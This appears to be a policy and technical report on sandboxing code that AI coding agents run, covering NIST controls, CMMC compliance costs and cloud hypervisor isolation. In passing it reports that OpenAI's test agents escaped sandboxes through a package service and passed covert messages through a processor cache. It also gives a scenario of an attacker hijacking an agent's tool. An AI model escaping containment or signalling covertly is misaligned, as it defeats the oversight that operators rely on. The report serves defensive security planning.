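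Neither approach determines what an agent may do with the access it needs. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives the example of an agent allowed to use a gym's booking service, with no limit on whose reservations it could act on. Even a perfect sandbox would have let the agent's requests through. CoSAI therefore wants a separate check on each action, covering who requested it, what it affects and the conditions under which it is taken.

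Blocking internet access causes far fewer problems for the coding service than for a company training models, because most customers' tests don't need a live website. The coding service can run customers' code without an internet connection by default and require customers to request an exception for the few projects that test against an outside service.

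## What the US federal control catalogue says about untrusted code

The US government's main catalogue of security controls, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), has rules for running untrusted code, and a few of them call for a virtual machine or a separate computer. But NIST left those few out of all three baselines, so an organisation can apply even the high baseline in full without sandboxing untrusted code.

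The catalogue has to suit everything from cloud servers to industrial equipment, so most controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. Many also have enhancements, which are numbered additions that make a control stricter or more specific. For example, CM-7 requires organisations to limit a system to the functions they need, and CM-7(6) is its sixth enhancement.

### Running suspect code in a confined environment

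CM-7(6) comes closest to describing an agent's sandbox. It requires certain user-installed software to run in a "confined physical or virtual machine environment with limited privileges". NIST intends it for software that is of doubtful origin or might contain malicious code, but the organisation lists the software it covers. The coding service could list every package that a run installs, or only one rarely used program, and meet the control either way.

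CM-7(7) applies to machine-executable code, the compiled form that a processor runs directly, if the code has little or no warranty or comes without its source code. An organisation may run such code only in a confined physical or virtual machine environment and with the explicit approval of people it has named. Open-source packages usually have no warranty, so their compiled parts would fall under this rule. A Python script arguably would not, because the processor runs the Python interpreter, which reads and executes the script. Read strictly, CM-7(7) could cover the compiled parts of a charting package but not the script that a model wrote to use it.

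NIST doesn't say whether someone must approve each program separately or can approve a whole class at once. At 10,000 runs a day, the coding service could only approve programs by class. CM-7(8) is stricter and bans such code unless there is a compelling need and the authorising official agrees.

SC-18 covers mobile code, which is any program or content that can travel across a network and run on another computer. NIST's examples are mostly web technologies such as JavaScript, but the definition is broad enough to include packages from a registry and scripts from a model provider's servers. The organisation decides which mobile code is acceptable, then authorises, monitors and controls its use. The enhancement SC-18(5) restricts permitted mobile code to "confined virtual machine environments". A separate physical computer would not meet that wording, even though it can isolate code better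 than a virtual machine.

SC-44 calls for a detonation chamber, an isolated environment where an organisation can open suspicious attachments, links and programs to identify malicious code quickly, before it reaches users. The coding service runs customers' code to get the results, but it could also use a detonation chamber to test new packages before adding them to its cache. However, a malicious package might do nothing harmful during the test.

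### Separating programs and successive runs

SC-39 requires a separate "execution domain" for each process. A system can meet this requirement by giving each process its own memory that other processes can't alter, which commercial operating systems already do. A container therefore meets SC-39, but so does a laptop that runs an agent's code with no sandbox. NIST mentions sandboxing and virtualisation as ways to isolate processes, but doesn't require either.

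The enhancement SC-39(1) requires hardware to help separate processes. NIST counts the memory-management circuits in ordinary processors, so separate machines aren't needed. Containers rely on the same circuits, so they would meet this requirement too.

SC-4 requires organisations to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources. It mainly covers leftover data, such as one customer's data remaining in memory that the system then gives to another customer. This supports the coding service's guarantee that nothing from one run reaches a later one. But NIST excludes covert channels from SC-4, so the control wouldn't cover two simultaneous runs that signal to each other through a processor's cache, as OpenAI's test agents did. NIST also excludes traces of data that a system has nominally deleted.

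### Controlling connections and the flow of information

SC-7 requires organisations to monitor and control traffic at a system's outer boundary and at "key" internal connections. Each organisation decides which internal connections are key, so an organisation that overlooked its package service could leave traffic between that service and its sandboxes unmonitored and still claim to meet SC-7.

Under the enhancement SC-7(5), an organisation blocks all network traffic, in both directions, except what it has approved. The sandboxes from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July could have met this wording, because the company had approved the connection to the package service. Under another enhancement, SC-7(21), the organisation isolates components that it chooses. It can use firewalls, separate networks or virtualisation, and NIST acknowledges that these isolate to different degrees.

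AC-4 controls where information may go, regardless of who has permission to read it. The organisation writes the rules and the system enforces them. For example, a rule could allow a run to receive packages but not to send a customer's code anywhere. NIST says AC-4 also applies to name lookups, but the control doesn't specify how thoroughly a system must check them for hidden data.

### What the baselines require

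The table shows which baselines include each control. It also gives a judgement on whether a well-configured container would satisfy the control's wording.

| Control | What it requires | Baselines that include it | Would a container satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-39 | A separate execution domain for each process | Low, moderate and high | Yes, as would an ordinary operating system |
| SC-7 | Monitoring and control of traffic at boundaries | Low, moderate and high | Yes, with suitable network controls |
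| SC-7(5) | Blocking all traffic except what someone has approved | Moderate and high | Yes, with suitable network controls |
| AC-4 | Enforcement of rules on where information may go | Moderate and high | Yes, with suitable network controls |
| SC-4 | No unintended transfer through shared resources | Moderate and high | Yes, if the system clears memory and storage between runs |
| SC-18 | Decisions about mobile code, and control of its use | Moderate and high | Yes |
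| CM-7(5) | An allowlist of programs | Moderate and high | Yes, but the list may block an agent's new scripts |
| SC-7(21) | Isolation of chosen components | High only | Possibly, depending on the components and the network |
| CM-7(6) | Confined environments for chosen user-installed software | None | Doubtful |
| CM-7(7) | Confined environments and approval for certain compiled code | None | Doubtful |
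| SC-18(5) | Confined virtual machines for mobile code | None | No |
| SC-39(1) | Hardware separation of processes | None | Yes |
| SC-44 | An isolated place to test suspicious files and programs | None | Yes |

Almost all the controls that a container might fail apply only if someone selects them. CM-8(3), which is in the moderate and high baselines, mentions sandboxing, but it is about finding unauthorised hardware and software on a system. An organisation can respond by moving the unauthorised component to a separate part of the network, which NIST says is commonly called sandboxing, or by just notifying someone.

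### Container or virtual machine, and who decides

CM-7(6) and CM-7(7) don't define "confined" or set a test for it. On a plain reading, a container is neither a physical machine nor a virtual one, so it doesn't meet the requirement. An organisation might argue that a server used only for containers is a confined physical environment. That reading would fit the wording, but hostile customers would still share a kernel, separated only by containers. gVisor is also hard to classify, because it gives each sandbox its own kernel but can run without the processor's virtualisation features.

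In a federal agency, the people responsible for the system would propose an interpretation, an assessor could challenge it, and the authorising official would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The coding service is a private company, so it makes the decision itself unless a contract or another rule requires the control.

The company's plan to use a new microVM for each run avoids most of this argument, because a microVM is plainly a virtual machine. But customers' tests may need administrator rights inside the guest, and a strict assessor might object that these are not "limited privileges", even if they gave the code no power over the host. The company should write down which privileges it means.

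### What "compliant" tells a customer

If a supplier truthfully says that its system meets the moderate baseline, a customer can expect network traffic to be blocked by default, programs to be restricted to an allowlist, and leftover data to be protected. The customer can't infer that untrusted code runs in a virtual machine, or in any sandbox. The same is true of the high baseline. It is useful to ask which enhancements the supplier added and what it wrote in the blanks.

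The program allowlist, CM-7(5), shows why the blanks matter. NIST lets organisations apply it at several levels, including whole applications and individual scripts. If the coding service lists only applications, it has to permit Python, which can then run any script. If it lists individual scripts, it blocks each new script the agent writes, because nobody could have listed it in advance. The sensible solution is to enforce a strict allowlist on the host, allow new code inside the sandbox, and record the reason for the exception.

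NIST expects organisations to add controls as well as make exceptions, especially against the insiders and skilled attackers that its baselines leave out. Hostile code in a sandbox is in a similar position to an insider, since the company itself let it in. The coding service could add these controls, none of which is in any baseline:

- CM-7(6), applied to every package, script and compiled program in a run, with a new microVM as the required environment.
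- SC-6, which protects resources through priorities or quotas, with a quota of 2 virtual processors and 4 GiB of memory for each run.
- SI-7(16), which limits how long a process may run unsupervised, set to 10 minutes.
- SI-14, on systems that don't persist, to require the company to destroy each microVM after use.
- SC-7(10), on preventing data theft, and SC-31, on covert channels.
- SC-5(1), which restricts people's ability to launch denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system, against other organisations.

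The baselines do more to support the guarantee that a run can't change its own record. All three include AU-9, which protects logs, and the high baseline adds AU-9(2), which requires an organisation to store logs on a physically separate system or component.

### NIST's overlays for AI

An overlay could make many of these choices in advance for everyone who runs agents. NIST plans five overlays for AI, in a series it now calls COSIS. They cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Both agent overlays will appear in NISTIR 8605D, which NIST plans to release last.

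NIST has published little so far. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's web page, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026. In that outline, NIST (2026) said it would release the first two drafts, a general overview and the predictive AI overlay, by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). The page listed neither draft when NIST updated it on 20 October. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

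The outline assumes that organisations have already applied the moderate baseline, so an overlay can focus on risks specific to AI. An overlay may include a control enhancement without its base control. This keeps the overlays short, but a start-up that adopted only the agent overlay would miss baseline controls such as SC-7(5), which blocks network traffic by default. NIST asked reviewers to suggest alternatives and said it would reconsider the assumption.

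The assumption also brings in the program allowlist, which conflicts with an agent's need to run new scripts. The agent overlay would be a good place to resolve this, because otherwise each organisation will have to write its own exception.

The predictive AI outline gives only a rough idea of what the agent overlay might contain. Its proposed controls include SC-39, but not CM-7(6), CM-7(7), SC-18 or SC-44. NIST says the list is incomplete, and the systems the outline covers, such as one that predicts machine failures, have little need to write and run programs. The draft text for SC-7(10) is about stopping attackers from extracting a model's design or training data. An agent overlay would also need to cover code that steals a customer's files.

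Even the finished overlays will be optional. NIST says organisations can use them as a starting point and adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

### The Five Eyes guidance

Agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. Besides its advice on logs, the guidance's section on isolation recommends separating systems to limit the damage from one agent's failure and putting high-risk agents in their own domains.

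The isolation section doesn't say whether a container is strong enough, when to use a virtual machine or which network traffic to block. A builder could follow it with anything from a firewall rule to a separate building. Elsewhere, ASD's ACSC and its partners are more specific about limiting damage:

- Test agents in a sandbox before putting them to work.
- Give agents access and independence in stages, using sandboxes or restricted connections to limit what they can do at first.
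- Make agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain.
- Keep earlier versions so that operators can undo unexpected changes in behaviour.
- Let agents use only approved versions of approved tools.

In one of the guidance's invented scenarios, a company gives a customer-support agent a scheduling tool from another supplier without properly reviewing the tool's permissions. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the agent to get into customers' accounts, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds because the agents are poorly separated. A strong sandbox around each agent would make it harder to reach the others, but the attacker could still misuse the support agent's own permissions.

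This guidance is advisory and sets no penalty for ignoring it. The agencies also recommend managing AI within existing security frameworks. For a builder who uses NIST's catalogue, that means going back to controls that still have blanks to fill in.

The agencies' firmest recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Many of the coding service's customers would consider their private code sensitive. If they followed the advice strictly, they would not give the service that code, however good its sandbox.

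## What defence contractors must meet

The Five Eyes advice to keep agents away from sensitive work is not binding. A defence contractor may let an agent work on sensitive code, but its contracts then require the contractor to protect that code. The rules set almost no standard for the sandbox itself, so the contractor's obligations depend mainly on what information the sandbox holds and who runs it.

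### The three levels

CMMC mostly checks requirements that other rules had already imposed. The Department of Defense (2024) designed it to replace a system that relied on contractors' own statements, which there was reason to doubt. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, reports that the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found that all ten were breaking NIST's requirements.

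| Level | Information protected | Requirements | Who assesses, under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, which is non-public information that a contractor receives or produces under a contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI, such as technical drawings and specifications | 110 | The contractor or an accredited private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in high-priority programmes that face skilled attackers | 110 plus 24 | A government assessment centre, every three years, after a private assessment at Level 2 |

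At every level, a senior official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. At Level 1, the company must meet every requirement to pass. At Level 2, a company that scores at least 80% can get a conditional pass and then has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements, although only some requirements can be deferred.

### The phase due in November 2026

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases, each starting on 10 November. Phase 1 began in 2025 with self-assessments. Phase 2 would have brought in private assessments in 2026, Phase 3 would have added Level 3 in 2027, and Phase 4 would have extended CMMC to all applicable contracts in 2028.

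Phase 2 did not begin on time, because the July suspension was still in force. The Department of Defense's official instructions, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, bar the department from demanding a private assessment at its discretion, although *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, a law firm's alert by Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026), suggests that it still can. The government can still inspect selected contractors itself. A contractor whose existing contract requires a private assessment remains bound by that requirement until the contracting officer changes the contract.

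The department blamed the cost to small companies, but it also faced a shortage of assessors. CSIS counted 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025, while the department's plan called for 4,452 private assessments in the fourth year.

A task force has since reviewed the programme. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, lists clearer marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security frameworks, a move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171 and a narrower restart of Phase 2. The department has not approved any of these.

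Private customers can be stricter than the government. CSIS found that large defence companies often demand Level 2 from their subcontractors, even when the work doesn't currently involve CUI. A small supplier may therefore need a certificate to win work.

### Requirements that affect running code

Six of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 Revision 2 apply most directly to untrusted code. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it fails to meet.

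| Requirement | What the contractor must do | Points lost if unmet |
|---|---|---|
| 3.13.6 | Block network traffic by default and allow only exceptions | 5 |
| 3.4.8 | Block listed unauthorised software, or allow only listed authorised software | 5 |
| 3.13.5 | Put publicly accessible parts of the system on a separate subnetwork | 5 |
| 3.4.9 | Control and monitor software that users install | 1 |
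| 3.13.13 | Control and monitor mobile code | 1 |
| 3.13.4 | Prevent unauthorised or unintended transfer of information through shared resources | 1 |

A contractor can't get a conditional pass while it fails any of the requirements worth five points in the table, but it could postpone the other three for up to 180 days. A contractor that allows all outbound traffic therefore fails at once, while one whose sandboxes leak data between runs may have months to fix the problem.

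The coding service's plan to allow only downloads from a package cache would meet 3.13.6. But a contractor could also meet it after approving a connection to a badly protected service, as is true of the parent control in NIST's main catalogue. To meet 3.13.5, the company would separate the website where customers submit jobs from the network that holds their code. This mainly protects the internal network from outsiders and does little to contain code already inside it.

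The software rule, 3.4.8, is less restrictive for agents than NIST's moderate baseline, which requires an allowlist. A contractor can instead block known malicious packages and let everything else run, including scripts a model has just written. However, a blocklist can't stop a malicious package that nobody has identified. Revision 3 removes the blocklist option and requires an allowlist. If the department adopts that revision, contractors will have to explain how an agent's new scripts count as authorised.

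The shared-resources rule, 3.13.4, has the same scope as SC-4 in the main catalogue, so it covers leftover data but not covert channels.

None of the 110 requirements mandates a sandbox or specifies how strong one must be. A contractor could meet all six requirements in the table while running an agent's scripts in a container, or directly on an engineer's laptop with a suitable firewall and blocklist.

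### Isolation at Level 3

Level 3 requires physical or logical isolation under requirement 3.13.4e from the supplement SP 800-172. NIST lists methods ranging from firewalls and virtualisation to complete physical separation. The aim is to divide a company's systems so that CUI stays in a protected part and an intruder can't move around easily. A contractor could satisfy the requirement by putting its CUI servers behind a firewall, without changing how it runs untrusted code.

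Two of the other Level 3 additions would be more useful to someone building a sandbox. One requires penetration tests, where specialists try to break in, at least once a year and after major security changes. The other requires the contractor to verify critical software with cryptographic signatures or special hardware, a check that could also be applied to the software that enforces the sandbox.

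SP 800-172 also contains a requirement to restore systems regularly from a known, trusted state, which is similar to the coding service's plan to start each run from a clean image. The department did not include this requirement among the 24.

### When the sandbox is inside the assessment

CMMC assesses the systems that handle protected information, so a contractor can reduce the work by limiting where CUI goes. Suppose a maker of aircraft parts wants a coding agent to update the software that controls its milling machines. If it runs the sandbox on its own servers, the treatment at Level 2 depends on whether CUI can get in:

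- If the sandbox holds CUI, such as a program that contains the dimensions of a military part, it is a CUI asset. The assessment covers it in full.
- If the sandbox could receive CUI but the company's policies are meant to keep CUI out, it is a "contractor risk managed asset". The company must describe it in its security plan, and an assessor normally reviews that description without testing the sandbox against every requirement. At Level 3, the assessor treats it as if it held CUI.
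- If the sandbox can't receive CUI, does nothing to protect CUI and is physically or logically separate from the systems that hold it, it is out of scope.

Systems that protect CUI are in scope even if they hold none. If a sandbox holds CUI, these systems would include the firewall, the network proxy and probably the log server. Any encryption that protects the CUI's confidentiality must use a module that the government has validated, which a proxy built in-house may lack.

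The cheapest option is to keep the sandbox out of scope by using it only for public or other unprotected code, on a network with no route to the design files. Company policy alone isn't enough, because an engineer could paste part of a specification into a prompt. Removing the protected parts of a file may not work either. Allison Giddens, co-owner of the manufacturer Win-Tech, told Congress in November that engineering drawings "can't be neatly separated or redacted" without losing details that suppliers need, MeriTalk reported.

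An agent usually works on a file by sending its contents to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. A contractor could build an excellent sandbox on its own premises and still send CUI to an unapproved cloud service. The contractor therefore has to approve the model provider as well as the sandbox, or run a model itself.

### When a commercial cloud sandbox holds CUI

If the parts maker buys the coding service instead, the service acts as its cloud provider. The parts maker must confirm that the service meets FedRAMP's moderate baseline or an equivalent standard before the service handles any CUI. An approved service that uses containers could therefore qualify where an unapproved one with strong microVMs would not.

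The contractor might instead rent virtual machines from an approved cloud provider and run its own sandbox there. The provider's approval would cover the rented infrastructure, but the contractor would still have to show that it had set up the sandbox properly.

The same contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, is hard to meet with short-lived sandboxes. A contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and the cloud provider must support these duties. The coding service destroys each microVM after at most 10 minutes, so there may be nothing left to preserve when someone discovers an attack. The service already plans to keep some records outside the microVM, but it also needs a way to save a suspicious microVM before destroying it.

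### What compliance costs

The department estimates that a small company's first private assessment at Level 2 costs about $102,000. CSIS reports that roughly $31,000 of this goes to the assessor, and the rest covers the company's own preparation, paperwork and time. Fuentes and colleagues give about $105,000, including the two later annual affirmations.

Both figures are for a company that already meets the 110 requirements. Contractors object that this leaves out the largest expense, which is buying equipment, hiring staff and fixing weak networks. The department replies that contracts have required these protections since 2017, so CMMC did not create the cost.

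Estimates that include this work are much higher:

- Fuentes and colleagues put the first-year cost of fixing gaps at $148,200 for a small company and $543,400 for a larger one, on top of the assessment.
- The Small Business Administration, another government agency, estimates that total costs can reach about $594,000.
- SmartCert, a company with five employees, received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any repairs it needed to pass. That is nearly $40,000 per employee.

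The department's answer is reasonable for a contractor that has handled CUI for years and promised to protect it. It is less convincing for a company seeking its first defence contract, which may have to pay the full cost before it can compete. The department also declined to promise to reimburse the cost of later assessments.

The Level 3 estimates do include the cost of implementation, because earlier contracts had not generally imposed the 24 additional requirements. The department expects a small company to spend $2.7 million once and $490,000 a year, and a larger one to spend $21.1 million once and $4.1 million a year. Over the three years that an assessment is valid, the total is about $4.2 million for the small company and $33.4 million for the larger one, on top of the cost of Level 2.

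Level 3 also requires a round-the-clock security operations centre and a team that can respond to an incident within 24 hours. A contractor could therefore spend millions on Level 3, with little of it going towards a sandbox, and still run untrusted code in ordinary containers.

The suspension saves contractors the cost of an outside assessment for now, but they must still pay to meet the requirements. A survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, found that most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

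### False affirmations

A company that falsely affirms its compliance can be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. The Act applies if the company knew the affirmation was false, avoided finding out the truth, or recklessly disregarded it. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money recovered.

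Several contractors have paid to settle such allegations. Washington Technology reports that Logzone paid roughly $500,000 after a department audit found that the nearly perfect score it had reported was badly wrong. According to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026), the $13 million ILC settlement followed a whistleblower's lawsuit and was the largest cybersecurity settlement under the Act so far.

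Lawyers warn that the suspension may increase this risk. A private assessment would have given the senior official some independent evidence, but the official now relies mainly on the company's own checks. Coding agents make those checks harder because an engineer can start using a hosted agent without telling the security team. Before signing, the official should find out which agents staff use, which files those agents can read and where the agents send those files.

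### Rules still to come

A proposed government-wide rule, updated on 23 June 2026, would extend requirements based on SP 800-171 to CUI under all federal contracts. Under that rule, a supplier to a civilian agency would face much the same questions about its sandboxes as a defence contractor, even if the department narrows CMMC.

Congress has also ordered security rules specifically for AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The section requires the department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI and then apply it through contract rules.

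Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *CMMC for AI?* explains that these rules will cover companies with defence contracts to develop, deploy, store or host the AI systems in question. The coding service could fall under them if it sold its agent to the department, but a parts maker that only used the agent to write its own software probably would not. When writing the rules, the department must weigh the security benefits against how much the rules would slow AI development.

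The law sets no deadline for the framework, but it required an update to Congress by 16 June 2026. Section 1512 of the same act ordered a review of how the department secures its AI systems, including commercial tools that protect them while they run. The report on that review was due by 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. It is unclear whether the department met either date.

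Contractors have nothing to implement under Section 1513 until the department writes the framework into their contracts, which could take years. CMMC also began with a defence authorisation act, for fiscal year 2020, and its requirements first appeared in contracts under the current rules in November 2025.

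## What cloud virtual machines provide

The coding service could rent its servers from a large cloud provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft already run virtual machines for customers who have no reason to trust one another, and they can spend far more on keeping those customers apart than a small company could. But the provider only separates the coding service from the provider's other customers. If the service runs code from 30 of its own customers on one rented machine, it has to keep those 30 apart itself.

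### How a provider separates its customers

Cloud virtual machines depend on a processor feature that lets the hypervisor control which parts of the server's memory each guest can reach. A guest's kernel keeps a table that translates the memory addresses its programs use. The processor then translates the result using a second table, which gives the data's real location in the server's memory. Only the hypervisor can change the second table, so a guest has no address for another guest's data.

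A conventional hypervisor also simulates disks and network cards on the same processors, which leaves more code open to attack. AWS's Nitro System, which dates from 2017, moves most of this work to dedicated hardware. The main processor runs only a small hypervisor, which AWS describes as "deliberately minimized and firmware-like".

AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that in normal operation the Nitro components never open an outbound connection. They wait for commands, check them and return results. OpenAI's package service, by contrast, had to contact the internet to work, and agents escaped through it.

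AWS staff can't log in to these servers. They can only run a limited set of audited maintenance commands, none of which can access customers' data, so even the most senior operator can't read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. The drawback is that engineers can't examine a faulty server directly, so they have to reproduce rare faults with the customer on separate test hardware.

The security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and supported AWS's claims, according to slides by AWS (2026), though a design review is weaker evidence than a serious attempt to break in. AWS has also written the limits on its operators into its service terms, so customers can enforce them.

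**Processor cores and memory.** Many processor cores run two threads at once. If the two threads belong to different customers, the core's caches can become a timing channel between them. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes how the company avoids this on EC2, its virtual machine rental service.

An ordinary AWS instance gets whole cores and its own memory for as long as it runs, and no other customer's code runs on those cores during that time. One type has 32 GiB of memory and 16 virtual processors, which are the two threads on each of eight cores. Unlike many hypervisors, AWS's doesn't save memory by keeping one copy of data that several guests have in common.

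The separation has two gaps. Cheaper "burstable" instances can share a core, but never at the same time, and AWS clears leftover data at each switch. Some instances also share the processor's largest cache with other instances. Customers can work out which sizes avoid sharing a cache, because AWS shows each instance the processor's real layout.

The coding service could copy the main idea on its own servers, giving each run a separate core at no extra cost. With 4 GiB of memory reserved for each run, a host with 64 virtual processors fits 30 runs, which use two virtual processors each. If each pair of virtual processors is one core, the runs take 30 cores and leave two for the host. The company would still have to clear each core between runs.

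The company can't keep customers off one another's cores if it packs runs tightly to save money. At 1 GiB per run, with no extra memory for the boundary, its 350 runs at busy times fit on three hosts, but giving each run its own core would take 12.

### What AWS has proved

Testing a hypervisor shows only that it kept guests apart in the cases tested. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every possible case within its scope. AWS has formally verified part of the hypervisor on servers with Graviton5, its latest in-house processor.

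Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the full hypervisor was too complicated to verify, because it also schedules virtual machines, moves them between servers and runs device drivers. Engineers therefore put the code that enforces separation into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created, but it can no longer access a guest's memory directly. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one. For example, the engine must erase one customer's memory before another customer can use it.

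Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what the proof establishes:

- Nobody without authorisation can read or change a guest's private data.
- Each verified operation does exactly what its specification requires.
- The code never stops with a runtime error.
- The code never makes certain memory mistakes, such as writing past the end of its allotted space.

The first property needs a precise definition of "read", and AWS uses one called noninterference. If two versions of the same server look identical to an outside observer but hold different private data in one guest, they must still look identical after any step the engine takes. Otherwise, the observer could learn something about the private data from the difference. The definition makes an exception for information that a guest is allowed to reveal (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*).

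Mulligan's announcement in December 2025 described the engine as correct "for all operations". Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026), who worked on the proof, give a narrower and more detailed account, although the proof had grown from about 260,000 lines to 330,000 by then. The table combines their list with the assumptions Saidi gives.

| Part of the system | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Creating, running and removing virtual machines | Proved |
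| Turning a guest's virtual processors on and off | Proved |
| Handling failed memory accesses and similar errors | Partly proved |
| Managing devices attached to a virtual machine | Planned |
| Delivering device signals (interrupts) to a guest | Planned |
| The compiler that turns the source code into a program | Assumed correct |
| The processor and other hardware | Assumed correct |

Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but Columbia Engineering made a similar claim in 2021 for SeKVM, a research hypervisor. Nitro is therefore better described as the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proof.

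The proof is still stronger evidence than the coding service could produce for its own servers, but it covers only the boundary between instances. If two customers' runs share an instance, the service's own software separates them. The service would have to give each customer a separate Graviton5 instance to benefit from the proof.

### Leaks through shared processors

The proof assumes correct hardware, and recent leaks between cloud customers have come from flaws in processors. VUSec, a research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, investigated whether such flaws matter in practice. Many specialists doubted that they did, because the attacks are slow and unreliable, require great expertise and work only if the attacker shares a processor with the victim.

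In 2025 the group combined two flaws known since 2018 into an attack called L1TF Reloaded, which worked on older Intel processors in Google Cloud. The researchers used one virtual machine to obtain a web server's private key from another in an average of 14.2 hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud*. Google had provided a server for the tests, so no real customer lost data.

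The same attack on AWS revealed only non-sensitive data about the host, from which the researchers learned that other virtual machines were present. AWS keeps customers' memory out of the range of addresses its hypervisor uses, and its side-channel paper had claimed that this made Nitro naturally immune to the original flaw. The test supports that claim for customers' data but not for the host's data.

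AWS told customers they didn't need to do anything. It also repeated its advice to separate workloads by instance, enclave (a protected virtual machine split off from an instance) or function (a program that runs on a service such as Lambda). Containers are not on that list, which is a good reason for the coding service not to rely on them to separate hostile customers.

Google had considered a similar defence years earlier. *Address Space Isolation (ASI)*, by Weisse, Shahid and colleagues, proposed limiting what the hypervisor can normally address, because existing fixes were either slow or incomplete. Google began using this defence on the affected processors after L1TF Reloaded. According to AWS's paper, Microsoft's Hyper-V also needed extensive changes of this kind to deal with the original flaw.

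Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Google and AWS patched their hypervisors. Google paid the researchers $151,515, its first award in the top tier of its cloud bounty programme. Few companies with a dozen servers could offer researchers that much to attack their systems.

**Other leaks.** In July 2025, *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* described a flaw in some AMD processors that let one virtual machine infer any data its neighbour had recently used.

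VMScape, another 2025 discovery, lets a guest read the host's memory. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that it affects all of AMD's Zen processors and some older Intel ones. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* gives the leak rate as 32 bytes per second.

In August 2026, researchers took a login token from a program on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs different customers' small programs on shared servers. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) reports that Cloudflare has since mitigated the attack.

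At 32 bytes per second, an attacker could read 19,200 bytes in a 10-minute run. At 12 bits per second, the attacker could read 900 bytes, which could include a password or a short token. The faster rate, equal to 256 bits per second, is above the 100 bits per second that the Defense Department considered high in 1985. The slower rate is well above the department's preferred limit of 1 bit per second. Those limits were also set for programs that cooperate to pass a message, while the victims here did not cooperate.

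Some fixes cause very little slowdown. The researchers who discovered VMScape measured a negligible slowdown from their fix, according to TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data*, while Linux Adictos gives a typical figure of about 1%. A 1% slowdown across the coding service's 12 hosts would use up about an eighth of one server's capacity. Some processors can use alternatives that may be faster, according to Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE*.

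The original L1TF flaw is harder to fix in software. The only measure that fully prevents it on affected processors slows them greatly, so providers chose measures that slow processors less, and L1TF Reloaded got around the ones Google used. Newer Intel processors fix the flaw in hardware.

A newer processor isn't always safer. In November 2026, AMD confirmed that Turin, its fifth generation of server processors, has three flaws of the type described in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*. AMD had previously said that processors of this design were not vulnerable to two of them, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). Neither AMD nor Google has reported attacks that use the flaws.

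The practical damage from this type of flaw has been small so far, and criminals have easier ways to steal data. Exploiting it takes expertise, but that may not protect customers for much longer, because OpenAI's test agents have already passed messages through a processor's cache, although researchers gave them technical help.

The risk also depends on how long an attacker can stay on the machine. A stranger who rents a virtual machine on the same physical server as the coding service's can keep it for days, which is long enough for an attack like L1TF Reloaded. An attacker who becomes a customer of the coding service gets a fresh microVM for at most 10 minutes at a time, which makes slow attacks much harder.

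Large providers can also prepare before the public learns of a flaw. AWS says it had protected its whole infrastructure against Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, before they were disclosed. Google says its staff worked in secret to protect critical systems against Reptar, a later flaw, before the agreed publication date. A company that runs its own servers usually starts this work only once the flaw is public.

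### Paying for fewer neighbours

Customers who don't accept these risks can pay to share less hardware. The table lists the main choices by their AWS and Google names.

| What the customer rents | What it shares with other customers | Who patches the hypervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Burstable instance (AWS) | The server, with turns on the same cores | The provider |
| Ordinary instance (AWS) | The server and sometimes its largest cache, but no cores | The provider |
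| Dedicated Instance or Dedicated Host (AWS), or sole-tenant node (Google) | Nothing on the server while the customer is using it | The provider |
| Bare-metal instance | Nothing on the server while the customer is using it | The customer, if it runs its own hypervisor |

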